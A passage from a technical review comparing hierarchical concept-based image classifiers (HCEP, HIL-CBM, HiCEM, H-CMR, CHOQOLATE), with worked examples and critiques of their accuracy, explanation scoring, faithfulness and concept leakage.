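| OMP | 45.8% | 57.4% | 70.7% | 15.6% → 17.5% | 36.6% → 41.0% |
| Hierarchical nearest neighbour | 28.1% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.9% → 34.9% | 44.1% → 28.7% |
| CBM | 24.7% | 44.0% | 78.5% | 30.5% → 45.6% | 60.0% → 97.3% |
| HCEP | 52.1% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 71.2% → 70.1% | 71.8% → 71.1% |

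With 12 training images per class, HCEP led on every measure. It was 6.3 points more accurate than OMP, and its precision was more than four times as high. Nguyen and colleagues attribute its advantage over the CBM to how little HCEP has to learn about its concepts. Twelve images are enough for a usable average, but the CBM must train a separate concept predictor on them.

HCEP's lead in accuracy shrinks to about four points with 50 images. With the full training set, HCEP is 5.5 points behind OMP and 13.3 behind the CBM, which also has much higher recall. In the abstract of the conference version, Nguyen and colleagues claim superior accuracy only for limited data and call it "competitive" otherwise, which is generous for ImageNet with all images.

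Nguyen and colleagues describe HCEP's accuracy as comparable to that of the other methods on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with a four-level tree. CIFAR-100 has no WordNet hierarchy in these experiments, so a language model built a tree from the class names and a root, with as many levels as needed. HCEP again had the best precision and recall among the interpretable methods, with five concepts per image to match the tree's depth. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another vision-language model, gave similar improvements on ImageNet with 12 images per class.

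OMP and HCEP both classified a photograph of a plow correctly, but OMP's support illustrates the method's low precision. It included the steps from "tracked vehicle" to "snowmobile" and from "device" to "typewriter keyboard", while HCEP gave the path artifact, instrumentality, implement, tool, plow. HCEP's path is easier to read, although "instrumentality" tells most people little about the photograph. OMP's list is less absurd than it looks, because each entry represents the difference between a concept and its parent. The step to "snowmobile" stands for whatever separates snowmobiles from other tracked vehicles, which might include a snowy background.

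### Marking a path with the same tree

Precision and recall are computed by comparing a method's output with the correct class's path in the same hierarchy that restricts HCEP's search. This gives an advantage to a method that can output only valid paths. If it describes a dog as animal, mammal, cat, two of its three entries are still correct. OMP is not limited to valid paths, and it loses precision whenever it uses a step from another branch, even a useful one. If it used the polar bear's step to describe a white dog, that would count as an error, even if the step does mean white fur.

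The fixed limit of 14 concepts also distorts the comparison. When trained on all images, the CBM found 97.3% of the correct concepts, but only 45.6% of those it selected were correct. If it selected 14 per image, about 6.4 were correct, which implies an average path of about 6.6 concepts. The same calculation for OMP gives a similar length of 6.0, so the assumption of 14 is plausible. With an average path of 6.6 concepts, lists of 14 that contained the whole path would have a precision of only about 47%, which the CBM nearly reached. HCEP stops when it reaches a class, so it can select fewer than 14 concepts.

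A useful control would be to take the class that the CBM predicts and look up its path in WordNet. With 78.5% accuracy, at least 78.5% of the photographs would get a perfect path, and many of the others would get the upper categories right. Both precision and recall would therefore be higher than HCEP's 70% and 71%. This argument doesn't work with only 12 images per class, because the CBM is then too inaccurate. Even a correct path would not explain the CBM's decision, because the lookup would add it afterward.

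Restricting the output to valid paths does not by itself guarantee a good score. Hierarchical nearest neighbour has the same restriction, but its precision with 12 images per class was 23 points below HCEP's. The difference must come from how HCEP fits the image and from the alternative paths it keeps. Nguyen and colleagues report that precision rose as they widened the beam from one path to 32, and that running time increased only modestly because a graphics card can process the paths in parallel.

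None of these scores measures whether the explanation matches what is in the picture. Panousis and colleagues at least had labels of what people saw in each photograph. Here, a high score means that the path agrees with the class label and the taxonomy. A language model generated the taxonomy for CIFAR-100, so if it misplaced a category, a method that reproduced the error would be scored as correct.

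### More than one correct path

WordNet is not strictly a tree, since a category can have several parents. A class can therefore have several valid paths, and HCEP selects one. Nguyen and colleagues score each method by comparing its support with the closest valid path, so HCEP is not penalized for choosing a different path from the one an annotator might prefer.

The differences along every valid path to a class add up to the same class vector. An ideal cat vector would therefore fit all of its paths perfectly, leaving no basis for choosing among them. For a real photograph, the choice depends on small deviations from the class average. Longer paths also have an advantage because each additional coefficient gives the fit more freedom, so the path a user sees may have been chosen more for its number of levels in WordNet than for anything visible in the image.

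HCEP also assumes that every image belongs to a class in the hierarchy. For an unusual member of a known class, such as a cat with three legs, Nguyen and colleagues expect the search to find the right path but leave a larger remainder, which could serve as a warning. HCEP would still give an object from a new class a path to an existing class, unless someone first added the new class to the hierarchy.

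They also acknowledge that a noisy hierarchy can produce incorrect paths. Ready-made taxonomies exist for some specialised fields, including radiology, skin lesions and species identification, but elsewhere the quality of the tree is uncertain. For those cases, they propose replacing the strict rule with a penalty that favours valid paths but still allows others, so that an incorrect branch in the taxonomy would do less damage.

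## Can the levels be linked without forbidding concepts?

A penalty during training can connect two levels of concepts while leaving every concept available for every photograph. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie et al., April 2026) uses such a penalty in a model called HIL-CBM. One half of the model uses general concepts to predict a coarse class, such as "dog", and the other uses specific concepts to predict a fine class, such as "Tibetan mastiff". Neither half can switch off anything in the other, so the two predictions can contradict each other, which cannot happen on a single path through a tree.

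### Two concept layers and two classifiers

An image network extracts features from the photograph, and two separate layers compute concept scores from those same features. Each layer's scores go to its own sparse classifier. Training adjusts the layers so that each concept's score correlates, across the images, with CLIP's similarity between the image and the corresponding phrase.

GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 coarse ones, CUB's 200 species into 70, and Places365's 365 scene types into nine. CIFAR-100 already had 20 superclasses. The coarse classes vary widely in size, from fewer than three species on average in CUB to about 40 scene types in Places365.

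Xie and colleagues chose to use only two levels. They cite psychological research showing that people usually first name an object at a middle level, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "border collie". They leave out "animal" because its typical features, such as being alive and breathing, are hard to see in a photograph. They also leave out terms like "canine" because these may mean little to users.

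### A loss for where to look

The first of the two linking losses concerns regions of the image. Grad-CAM, a standard technique, uses gradients to estimate how much each region contributed to an output. It produces one map for the coarse concepts together, M_H, and one for the fine concepts together, M_L. The visual consistency loss is the squared difference between them:

L_vis = ‖M_H − M_L‖²

Suppose an image has three regions: head, body and sky. If the coarse map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the fine map is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the loss is 0.16 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.32. Training can reduce it by moving the fine concepts' attention from the sky to the head. (The printed formula takes the gradient of each layer's output with respect to the other layer. Since the layers run side by side, that gradient would be zero. The text around it describes the comparison of maps given here.)

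The loss doesn't require a table of which fine concepts belong to which coarse ones, and training with it doesn't produce one. Each map sums all the concepts at its level, so the loss doesn't link "black and white fur" to "has four legs" specifically. Two identical maps can also both highlight the snow behind the dog.

### A loss for agreement

The second loss is meant to prevent pairs such as "cat" and "golden retriever". It puts the outputs of both classifiers into one long list and applies a single softmax, so that the coarse and fine classes share a total probability of 1. For a border collie, the loss then works out as

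L_TK = −ln q(dog) − ln q(border collie)

where q is the probability in the combined list. Its lowest value is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, when each of the two correct labels has a probability of one half.

The loss formula doesn't contain the taxonomy, although Xie and colleagues describe the loss as directly penalising predictions that violate it. Suppose that, for an image of a border collie, a model gives "dog" 0.45, "cat" 0.05, "border collie" 0.30, "golden retriever" 0.15 and "Persian cat" 0.05. The loss is 2.00. Exchanging the values for the retriever and the Persian cat leaves it at 2.00, although the model now confuses the collie more with a cat than with another dog. The loss encourages agreement only by rewarding the correct answer at each level, since two correct answers always agree. When the fine answer is wrong, the loss doesn't favour classes in the right group. A loss that favoured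 them could add up the probabilities of all dog breeds and compare the sum with the coarse probability of "dog".

Training has two stages. The classifiers first learn separately, with a sparsity penalty that sets most weights to zero. They then train together on

loss = CE_H + CE_L + 0.1 · L_TK

where the CE terms are the usual classification losses for the two levels. Only the weights that survived the first stage can change, so the second stage adds no concepts to any class.

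### More accurate, for reasons that remain unclear

With CLIP as the image network, HIL-CBM is more accurate than CF-CBM in all four comparisons, though in one of them by only 0.05 points:

| Accuracy for the fine classes | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CF-CBM, class names as concepts | 79.50% | 77.40% |
| HIL-CBM, class names as concepts | 79.55% | 78.71% |
| CF-CBM, attributes in patches | 73.20% | 78.45% |
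| HIL-CBM, descriptive phrases | 75.34% | 79.43% |

The models in the last two rows differ in more than how they link levels. CF-CBM's attributes must come from patches, while HIL-CBM scores its phrases on the whole image, and the two models use different lists of concepts. Still, the results show that a hierarchical model can reach this accuracy without a mask that might encode a guess at the class.

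To see what the losses contribute, Xie and colleagues trained versions without them, using a ResNet as the image network:

| Fine accuracy (coarse accuracy) | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 73.90% (81.35%) | 72.03% (75.55%) |
| Visual loss only | 74.80% (82.47%) | 72.74% (77.62%) |
| Agreement loss only | 74.75% (82.75%) | 74.90% (78.43%) |
| Both | 75.35% (83.08%) | 75.54% (81.50%) |

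On Places365, the visual loss on its own lowered fine accuracy from 45.41% to 44.09%, but both losses together raised it to 47.59%.

Xie and colleagues tested whether HIL-CBM benefits only from having more concepts, since it has two lists of them. They gave the label-free flat model of Oikarinen and colleagues the same total number of concepts as HIL-CBM. The flat model's accuracy barely rose, from 74.31% to 74.39% on CUB and from 71.95% to 72.09% on ImageNet. They conclude that HIL-CBM's gain comes from the hierarchy.

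The control rules out the number of concepts as the explanation for the gain in fine accuracy, but the second stage of training could also explain it, because the version without the agreement loss skips that stage. According to the published formula, the second stage has no sparsity penalty. In the first stage, the penalty shrinks even the weights it doesn't reduce to zero, and letting them grow back can improve a classifier that has no hierarchy. On ImageNet, most of the gain came with the second stage. Training a flat model with the same extra stage would show how much of the gain depends on the coarse classes.

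### One in six explanations contradicts itself

The fine prediction belongs to the predicted coarse class for 89.64% of photographs on CUB and 84.40% on ImageNet. A user therefore sees explanations for two incompatible answers for roughly one in ten bird photographs and one in six ImageNet photographs. Without the agreement loss, the predictions agreed for 87.51% and 80.75% of photographs, so most of the agreement comes from training both classifiers on the same labelled images.

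Simply looking up the coarse class from the fine prediction would remove the contradictions between the levels. On ImageNet, 87.77% of the fine predictions fall into the correct coarse class, while the coarse classifier is right for only 81.50%. On CUB, the figures are 84.32% and 83.08%. If these figures come from the same ResNet models, as seems likely, the lookup would also be more accurate than the coarse classifier. But the general concepts would then explain nothing, because the coarse answer would no longer depend on them.

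A contradiction can also be useful, since it shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Xie and colleagues describe how a person might then correct the coarse class, after which a mask limits the fine classifier to the classes in that group. In their example, this was enough to produce the right fine class. HIL-CBM's mask removes classes rather than concepts, and only at a person's request.

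In another example, the model predicted the right coarse class but mistook a bell tower for a church, partly because of the concept "a bell". Moving some of that concept's weight from "church" to "bell tower" fixed the prediction. Such an edit also affects every other photograph with a bell. Xie and colleagues do not report how often either kind of correction works, and argue that choosing a correction is too subjective for a standard test.

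### What fifty raters could judge

Xie and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate explanations for 35 ImageNet photographs from 1 to 5. They again used the label-free flat model as the comparison.

| | Flat model | HIL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the explanation help you understand the classification? | 2.85 | 3.39 |
| How far do you agree that the explanation is accurate? | 2.84 | 3.38 |
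| Share answering "a lot" or "a great deal" to the first question | 33.6% | 50.5% |

The difference is a little over half a point on both questions, with standard deviations of about 1.2. HIL-CBM's explanations had an advantage because they included a familiar category and a second list of features. The comparison would have been fairer if the flat model's display had also included the category name.

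The second question seems to test whether the explanation is true of the model, which the raters had no way to know. They saw a photograph, a class and some phrases, so they could judge whether the phrases fitted the picture and were good reasons for the class. For both models, the average answers to the two questions differ by only 0.01, which suggests that the raters treated them as nearly the same question.

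Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), they held that only faithfulness can be judged without asking people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on explanation methods that cannot be describing what the model learned, because randomising the model's weights does not change their output.

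The ratings do not meet this requirement, because the raters would have seen the same page and given the same scores if the phrases had come from a model that classified the photographs by their backgrounds. A test of faithfulness would have to change the model or its inputs, as Srivastava and colleagues did when they deleted all but the five largest weights of each class. Even such tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

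### Finding onions inside "vegetables"

HIL-CBM takes its fine concepts from a language model. Hill and colleagues, in work for the 2026 ICLR conference, look for them inside a model that has learned only coarse ones. They start from a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a short vector instead of a single score. The model computes one vector for the concept being present, c⁺, and one for its absence, c⁻, and mixes them according to the probability p that it is present:

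c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The classifier reads these vectors, which have 16 numbers each in the experiments. They can hold much more than a yes or no. If a recipe depends on which vegetables are on the counter, training has a reason to store that information in the vector for "contains vegetables". For someone who reads only the word "vegetables", this is leakage. Hill and colleagues treat it as a source of new concepts, and their method, Concept Splitting, has four steps:

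1. Train a CEM with labels for the coarse concepts only.
2. Collect the vectors for one concept from all training images and separate those where the model found the concept from those where it didn't.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group. This is a network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, here with 12,288 entries.
4. Treat each entry as a possible sub-concept, and label an image as having it if the entry is active.

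An entry has no name at first. A person can name it by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, or software can search for a fitting word. A new model, the Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM), which contains both levels, then trains on the labels.

Concept Splitting finds only one level of sub-concepts. A follow-up, *Digging Deeper* (2026), replaces the autoencoder with a hierarchical one that can also find refinements of a sub-concept, such as "red apple" below "apple".

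### A parent is as likely as its likeliest child

HiCEM reverses the direction of CF-CBM. A coarse concept doesn't decide which fine ones are available. Its own probability comes from them:

p(parent) = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the highest probability among the positive children, which occur only when the parent is present, and p⁻ is the highest among the negative children, which occur only when the parent is absent. The model uses a smooth approximation of the maximum so that training can adjust all the children.

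Suppose the positive children of "contains vegetables" are "onion" at 0.7 and "carrot" at 0.4, and the most likely negative child is at 0.2. The parent's probability is then ½ (0.7 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.75.

The formula assumes that both lists of children are complete. Hill and colleagues explicitly state the positive half of this assumption, that a parent can be present only if one of its positive children is. Suppose the photograph shows a potato, and "potato" is not on the list. If "onion" gets 0.05, "carrot" gets 0.03 and the likeliest negative child gets 0.1, the parent's probability is ½ (0.05 + 0.9) = 0.475. The model therefore rates vegetables as more likely absent than present. Even if every negative child had a probability of 0, the parent would reach only 0.525.

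Training also penalises a wrong answer for the parent, and the easiest correction may be to raise the score for "onion" on photographs of potatoes. Training on the "onion" labels counteracts this, but where those labels are noisy, the model could become more accurate on the parent by predicting a child concept that isn't in the image.

Concept Splitting does not guarantee a complete list of fine concepts, and the evaluation shortens the list further. For all datasets except ImageNet, Hill and colleagues kept a bank of known fine concepts, such as individual vegetables, that the first model never saw. They matched each one to the dictionary entry that predicted it best and discarded the entries without a match. Someone applying the method to new data would have no such bank and have to choose among thousands of unnamed entries.

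The assumption is nevertheless easy to meet in most of the tests, because the researchers made the coarse concepts by grouping fine ones, so each coarse concept has a complete list of fine ones. In their dataset of computer-generated kitchens, for example, "contains vegetables" covers exactly five ingredients.

Hill and colleagues also tried clustering in place of the autoencoder. Clustering assigns every training image to exactly one group, so the list of children is complete for those images. Switching to clustering raised HiCEM's accuracy on CUB from 74% to 76%. They still prefer the autoencoder because it needs less computation and no extra step to merge duplicate sub-concepts.

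### Does the extra level cost accuracy?

The six test datasets are sums of two handwritten digits, coloured shapes, photographs of animals, the kitchens, CUB and ImageNet. Performance on fine concepts is measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| | Digit sums | Shapes | CUB | Animals | Kitchens | ImageNet |
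|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, coarse concepts only | 92% | 89% | 76% | 98% | 66% | 79% |
| CEM, coarse and discovered concepts side by side | 93% | 87% | 79% | 98% | 66% | – |
| HiCEM | 92% | 87% | 74% | 98% | 65% | 78% |
| ROC-AUC of HiCEM's fine concepts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |
| The same without labels from Concept Splitting | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 | – |

Hill and colleagues emphasise that HiCEM is never more than two points less accurate than the original CEM. The second row is a better comparison for judging the hierarchy itself, because that model has the same discovered concepts without the parent-child structure. It is five points more accurate than HiCEM on CUB and within a point of it elsewhere, and it recognises the fine concepts equally well. The improvement over the last row therefore comes from the new labels, not from the hierarchy.

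The coarse concepts remain easy to recognise, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 or higher on every dataset. However, ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A parent concept that scored 0.525 on every photograph of a potato could still have a perfect ROC-AUC if all photographs without vegetables scored lower.

### Naming the discovered concepts

ImageNet has no bank of fine concepts, so Hill and colleagues ran a study with human participants. They used CLIP to label each discovered concept with the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000 common English words. Twenty volunteers, mainly students, colleagues, friends and family, then answered two kinds of questions.

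The first question was whether the new word was an example of the parent concept. Participants answered "yes" in 60.6% of cases and "they are the same" in another 7.3%, for the published total of 67.9%. The total for random words was 4.0%. The second question was whether an image labelled with a discovered concept actually showed it. Participants answered "yes" in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images.

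Random words and images are a weak baseline, and 38.7% of the answers about labelled images were "no". Such an answer can mean that the label was wrong or that the software chose a poor name for a sensible group. Still, the second question asks whether the concept is in the picture, which people can check, whereas the raters of HIL-CBM had to judge a model whose workings they could not see.

### Corrections at both levels

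A person can correct HiCEM at either level. Marking a coarse concept as present or absent replaces its mixed vector with the vector for that state. Marking a child concept as absent sets its probability to zero. If the person marks "onion" as present, the model sets the probability of "onion" to one and those of all its siblings to zero, and it also marks the parent as present.

That last rule brings back a restriction that the model otherwise avoids. A kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, and HiCEM can predict both. But when a person confirms the onions, the rule removes the carrots from the vector that the classifier receives. The rule suits children that exclude each other, such as the digits 4, 5 and 6 under "greater than three", but it can delete correct information when children can occur together.

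Corrections to coarse concepts raised accuracy as much in HiCEM as in a CEM. Corrections to discovered concepts usually helped too, though some had no effect or made the result slightly worse. On CUB and the kitchens, these corrections helped HiCEM more than the CEM that had the same concepts without the hierarchy. This is the clearest benefit of the hierarchy in these experiments. It may be partly because confirming a child concept in HiCEM also sets the values of its parent and siblings, while the same correction in the CEM changes only one concept.

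### Relations written as rules

HiCEM's hierarchy allows only one relation, that of a child to its parent. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, let a model learn logical rules between concepts. In their Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), a neural network predicts a few source concepts from the image, and rules derive the rest. One rule it learned for CUB is

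black throat ← not yellow throat

and one for CIFAR-10 is

hooves ← long neck

Each concept has several rules, five on CUB and ten on the other datasets. For each image, a second network assigns them probabilities, and the concept's own probability is

p(concept) = Σ_k p(rule k) · (1 if rule k is satisfied, otherwise 0)

The model also learns a priority for every concept. A rule may use only concepts with a higher priority than the concept it defines, which prevents circular reasoning such as deriving hooves from a long neck and a long neck from hooves.

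A yellow throat makes the first rule for "black throat" false, but other rules for that concept can still apply, and a person can read all of them in advance. Experts can add or change rules during training, or forbid one concept from influencing another. On a task with handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others, and the model stayed accurate with far fewer labels.

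The weak point is the network that chooses the rules, which receives both the parent concepts and a vector with other information from the image. Debot and colleagues prove that two rules per concept are enough for H-CMR to represent any yes-or-no classification, and their proof shows how. If the rules for "hooves" are "long neck" and "not long neck", exactly one of them is satisfied for any image, so the network can produce either answer by choosing between them. The explanation would be a valid rule with true premises, but the choice of rule would have determined the decision. Masks that carry answers pose the same problem in another form. A term in the training objective favours rules that resemble the concepts present in the examples, which discourages such pairs but doesn't exclude them.

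H-CMR predicts concepts about as accurately as the models it was compared with, and correcting one concept can change its predictions for others. For example, correcting "yellow throat" can change "black throat" and everything derived from it. Corrections raised H-CMR's accuracy far more than that of a network that predicts each concept separately. In the main experiment, the corrections followed the order of H-CMR's graph, starting with the concepts that influence the most others. When the order was random on CUB, H-CMR did worse than a model that learns statistical correlations between concepts without a hierarchy.

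### Merging concepts upwards

*CHOQOLATE* (September 2026) starts from the fault in CLIP that can raise the score for "tusks" when no tusks are visible. In pictures of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" similarly rise and fall together. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel therefore merge related concepts into eight nodes, without specifying which concepts belong together. A second layer then computes the class from the nodes.

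Each node combines its concept scores u with a formula from decision theory, the Choquet integral:

node = Σ a_j u_j + Σ [b_jl min(u_j, u_l) + c_jl max(u_j, u_l)]

The second sum runs over all pairs of concepts. All weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. A pair's minimum is high only if both concepts score highly, and its maximum is high if either does. Suppose "muzzle" scores 0.8 and "tail" 0.3. With a weight of 0.5 on "muzzle" alone, 0.3 on the minimum and 0.2 on the maximum, the node's value is 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.65. Splitting the weights on the minimum and maximum equally between the two concepts gives "muzzle" a total share of 0.75 and "tail" 0.25, and these shares form the explanation.

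After CHOQOLATE was trained on the cats, dogs and cars, one of its nodes combined ear, muzzle and torso, and another combined bodywork, license plate and engine. The groups have no names, so a user has to guess from a cloud of words what unites each one. Most nodes depend on very few concepts. On a scale where 0 means a node depends equally on all concepts and 1 means it depends on only one, CHOQOLATE scored 0.92 on this dataset, and four other methods scored between 0.39 and 0.40.

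Accuracy was 95% with these three classes but only 34% with CUB's 200 species, where eight nodes are too few for any of the methods. Each node has a weight for every ordered pair of concepts, including a concept with itself, or about 51,000 weights for CUB's 226 concepts. The method therefore cannot yet organise the lists of several thousand concepts for which a hierarchy would be most useful. Because no weight is negative, an explanation can never include the absence of a feature, such as ears in a picture of a car.

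The positive weights make it easy to delete a concept after training, which allows a test that ratings cannot provide. In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the waterbirds and landbirds in the training set had the matching background. When the images are grouped by bird type and background, the unmodified model classified only 47% of its worst group correctly. Deleting the background concepts raised this to 68%, with a standard deviation of ten points between runs. On a dataset of faces in which hair colour is tied to gender, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 24% to 38%.

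These changes show that the deleted concepts had influenced the predictions roughly as their names suggest. The model still did badly on the worst groups, so other concept scores may contain some of the same information. That would be unsurprising, because the model is built on the observation that CLIP's scores for different concepts are correlated.

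## Which explanations does a hierarchy rule out?

A tree with three levels below the root and three children per node contains 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 concepts. A flat model that reports three of them can choose from

39 · 38 · 37 / 6 = 9,139

different sets. A model that reports a path from the root to the bottom also names three concepts, but it has only 27 options, one for each concept at the bottom. The path rule therefore excludes 99.7% of the flat model's three-concept explanations.

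A mask excludes fewer. Suppose that a concept may be active only if its parent is, and that several parents can be active together. This leaves 55 sets of three: the 27 paths, 18 sets with two top concepts and a child of one of them, nine with a top concept and two of its children, and the set of all three top concepts. The gap between masks and paths widens when the model can also choose how many concepts to report:

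| | Sets of three concepts | Sets of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 9,139 | about 550 billion |
| Mask | 55 | about 389 million |
| Single path | 27 | 27 |

Under the mask, a bottom concept has two options, on and off. A middle concept is either off, or on with any combination of its three children, so it has 1 + 2³ = 9 options. A top concept has 1 + 9³ = 730 options, and three top concepts together have 730³. CF-CBM has only two levels, and its attributes can have several parents, so its mask is looser than the one in this example.

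Each of the 27 classes at the bottom of the tree has its own path, so anyone who has the tree and the predicted class can write down the path without seeing the photograph. Any part of the explanation that is specific to the photograph must come from elsewhere, such as the coefficients in HCEP or the phrases at each node of a Concept Flow Model. WordNet is a partial exception because some of its classes have more than one path.

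### What the reader gains

Ruling out most of the 9,139 sets loses nothing useful. They include combinations that no single object could have, such as a cat with car doors. In one case, the phrase "car doors" helped a flat model recognise a cat. A tree keeps such phrases out of the animal branch, although they can still appear at the root.

A hierarchy also makes comparisons easier to follow. A flat explanation of one class among 27 has to distinguish it from 26 others at once. On a path, each of the three steps compares the chosen branch with two siblings, which makes six comparisons in all. In Wang and Paschke's cat example, "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" separate domesticated animals from frogs, birds and deer. "Sensory whiskers" then helps to tell the cat from a dog or a horse. The phrases distinguish siblings because the prompt to GPT-4.1-mini listed each class's siblings and asked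 for traits that set the class apart from them.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* suggests a related use, asking what the model would predict if a border collie had golden fur. Limiting the answer to dogs makes the question more manageable. The paper doesn't test how well people can use such answers, which help only if the person is asking about a sibling class. Someone who wonders why a gull is not a boat needs a comparison much higher in the tree.

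### Four kinds of evidence

Some of the excluded explanations would have been correct. The table compares four cases across CF-CBM's hard mask, a Concept Flow Model's routing through a class tree, HCEP's single path and HIL-CBM's soft link. In every case, the concept must already be in the model's list.

| | Hard mask | Tree routing | Single path | Soft link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible concept under an inactive parent | only through another active parent | only if a node on the path has it | no | yes |
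| Unusual trait of a class member | only through another active parent | only if a node on the path has it | only as a larger remainder | yes |
| Cue shared by distant branches | yes, if the table lists it under both | yes, if it appears in both branches | not under its own name | yes |
| Evidence against a class | yes, unless the mask removes it | yes, but the displayed path can omit it | no | yes, within one level |

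A parent concept can be inactive even when its name has a high CLIP similarity to the image, because CF-CBM learns separately which concepts to switch on. In one CUB photograph that Panousis and colleagues examined, species names with low similarity were active more often than those with high similarity, the reverse of the average pattern. When a parent is inactive, attributes that depend on it alone cannot appear in the explanation.

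Overlapping parents can make up for this. Panousis and colleagues show a photograph of a black swan that the 20 phrases for its own class describe poorly. CF-CBM selected more suitable phrases from the lists of other classes, which were available because the model usually activates hundreds of class names at once. If it had activated only "black swan", the high level would have been exactly right, but the explanation would have been worse.

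Explanations for atypical members of a class can leave out visible features even when the parent is correct. Many young gulls have streaked brown plumage. In the earlier example with three birds, the table lists "brown streaks" only under "sparrow". If "gull" is the only active bird, the mask removes the visible streaks and permits a white belly and webbed feet, which describe an adult. HCEP gives the young gull the same path as an adult. The soft link keeps "brown streaks" available, although the model may have learned to give it little weight for gulls.

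Training on class-level labels makes this worse, with or without a hierarchy. Saralajew and colleagues found that two standard flat models reached about 95% concept accuracy on CUB when scored against the class-attribute table. A model that predicted each photograph's own labels would score only about 82%, because that is how often the table agrees with those labels. The other 13 points must come from predicting what is typical of the species.

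Saralajew and colleagues also checked where a model that uses small image patches found its evidence. After training on class-level labels, the model's strongest response was close to the correct location for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for individual photographs, the shares were 59% and 46%. If a bird has a typical head but unusual plumage, a model trained on class-level labels is therefore likely to describe the usual plumage.

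Water that appears behind both gulls and boats poses a different difficulty, because a tree puts the two classes far apart. CF-CBM's shared table can list "water" under both classes, so either one makes the concept available. In a Concept Flow Model, "water" can appear separately in the animal and vehicle branches, so a reader sees two entries with different weights and no sign that they are the same cue. Wang and Paschke acknowledge that a fixed tree may not suit tasks with overlapping categories.

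HCEP has no entry for water. Its class vectors are averages of photographs, so if most photographs of gulls and boats show water, the steps from "bird" to "gull" and from "vehicle" to "boat" probably contain some water too. The background can therefore influence the path unnoticed, because these steps are labelled only "gull" and "boat". HIL-CBM can use a single "water" concept with a separate weight for each class.

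A hard mask does the most damage to evidence against a class. In a flat model, webbed feet can have a negative weight for "kingfisher". CF-CBM's class weights can also be negative, but suppose it mistakes a gull for a kingfisher and activates only the name "kingfisher". The table doesn't list webbed feet under that name, so the mask removes the attribute that would have counted against the mistake. The remaining attributes, a white belly, a long bill and a crest, all fit a kingfisher. If "gull" is also active, webbed feet become available again.

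The mask also hides whether the model failed to detect a concept or was not allowed to use it, since the concept contributes zero either way. A person checking the kingfisher would have reason to doubt the label if the model had detected no crest, but a zero caused by the mask would not be evidence about the bird.

In a Concept Flow Model, evidence for one branch lowers the probability of its siblings, but the displayed path lists only the most active concepts. HCEP's negative coefficients describe directions in the vector space and cannot be read as evidence against a class. HIL-CBM allows negative weights at each level, but a general concept that counts against "dog" has no direct effect on "border collie".

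### Restricting the model or only its explanation

A classifier may still use a concept that has been removed from its explanations. If the class prediction depends only on the permitted concepts, restricting them limits what the classifier can use. If information about the class also reaches the prediction by another route, the restriction may change only the explanation.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure the difference. Many concept models predict the class y from the concepts c together with some extra information z, which they call a side channel. For an image x,

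p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. The side channel can be a vector of unnamed numbers or a mask that the model predicts from the image. To disable it, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. At a score of 60%, four predictions in ten depend on the side channel. (By the bound they cite, 1,000 test images determine the score to within about 4.3 points at 95% confidence, not the two points in their example.)

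The experiments tested five kinds of model on photographs of celebrities and on sums of handwritten digits. Training for accuracy alone produced low scores, even for models that could have solved the task from the concepts. Penalizing the difference between the two kinds of prediction raised the scores, and could do so with little loss of accuracy. For one linear model on the celebrity photographs, the most accurate version with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. With the penalty, the model's largest weights also moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

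CF-CBM was not among the five, but its switches fit the definition of a side channel because the model computes them from image vectors rather than concept scores. The test would replace each switch with its average over the training photographs. If most predictions stayed the same, the masks of individual photographs would have little effect on the answers and would mainly shape the explanations. If many changed, the answers would depend on those masks, but the score would not show whether that was due to useful context or leakage through the mask.

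Among the hierarchical models, HCEP comes closest to restricting which concepts the model uses, since its final classifier receives only the coefficients on the chosen path. In a Concept Flow Model, concepts on other branches still affect which class wins, so leaving them off the displayed path changes the explanation but not the prediction. With CF-CBM, a mask could remove "water" from a gull's explanation while the switches still respond to the water. The background would then still influence the prediction, but the explanation would omit the only word that could reveal that influence.

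Saralajew and colleagues observed a gap of this kind in a CEM, the type of model HiCEM is based on. They blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, such as the wing for a wing colour. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, so a person reading the scores would hardly have noticed a change.

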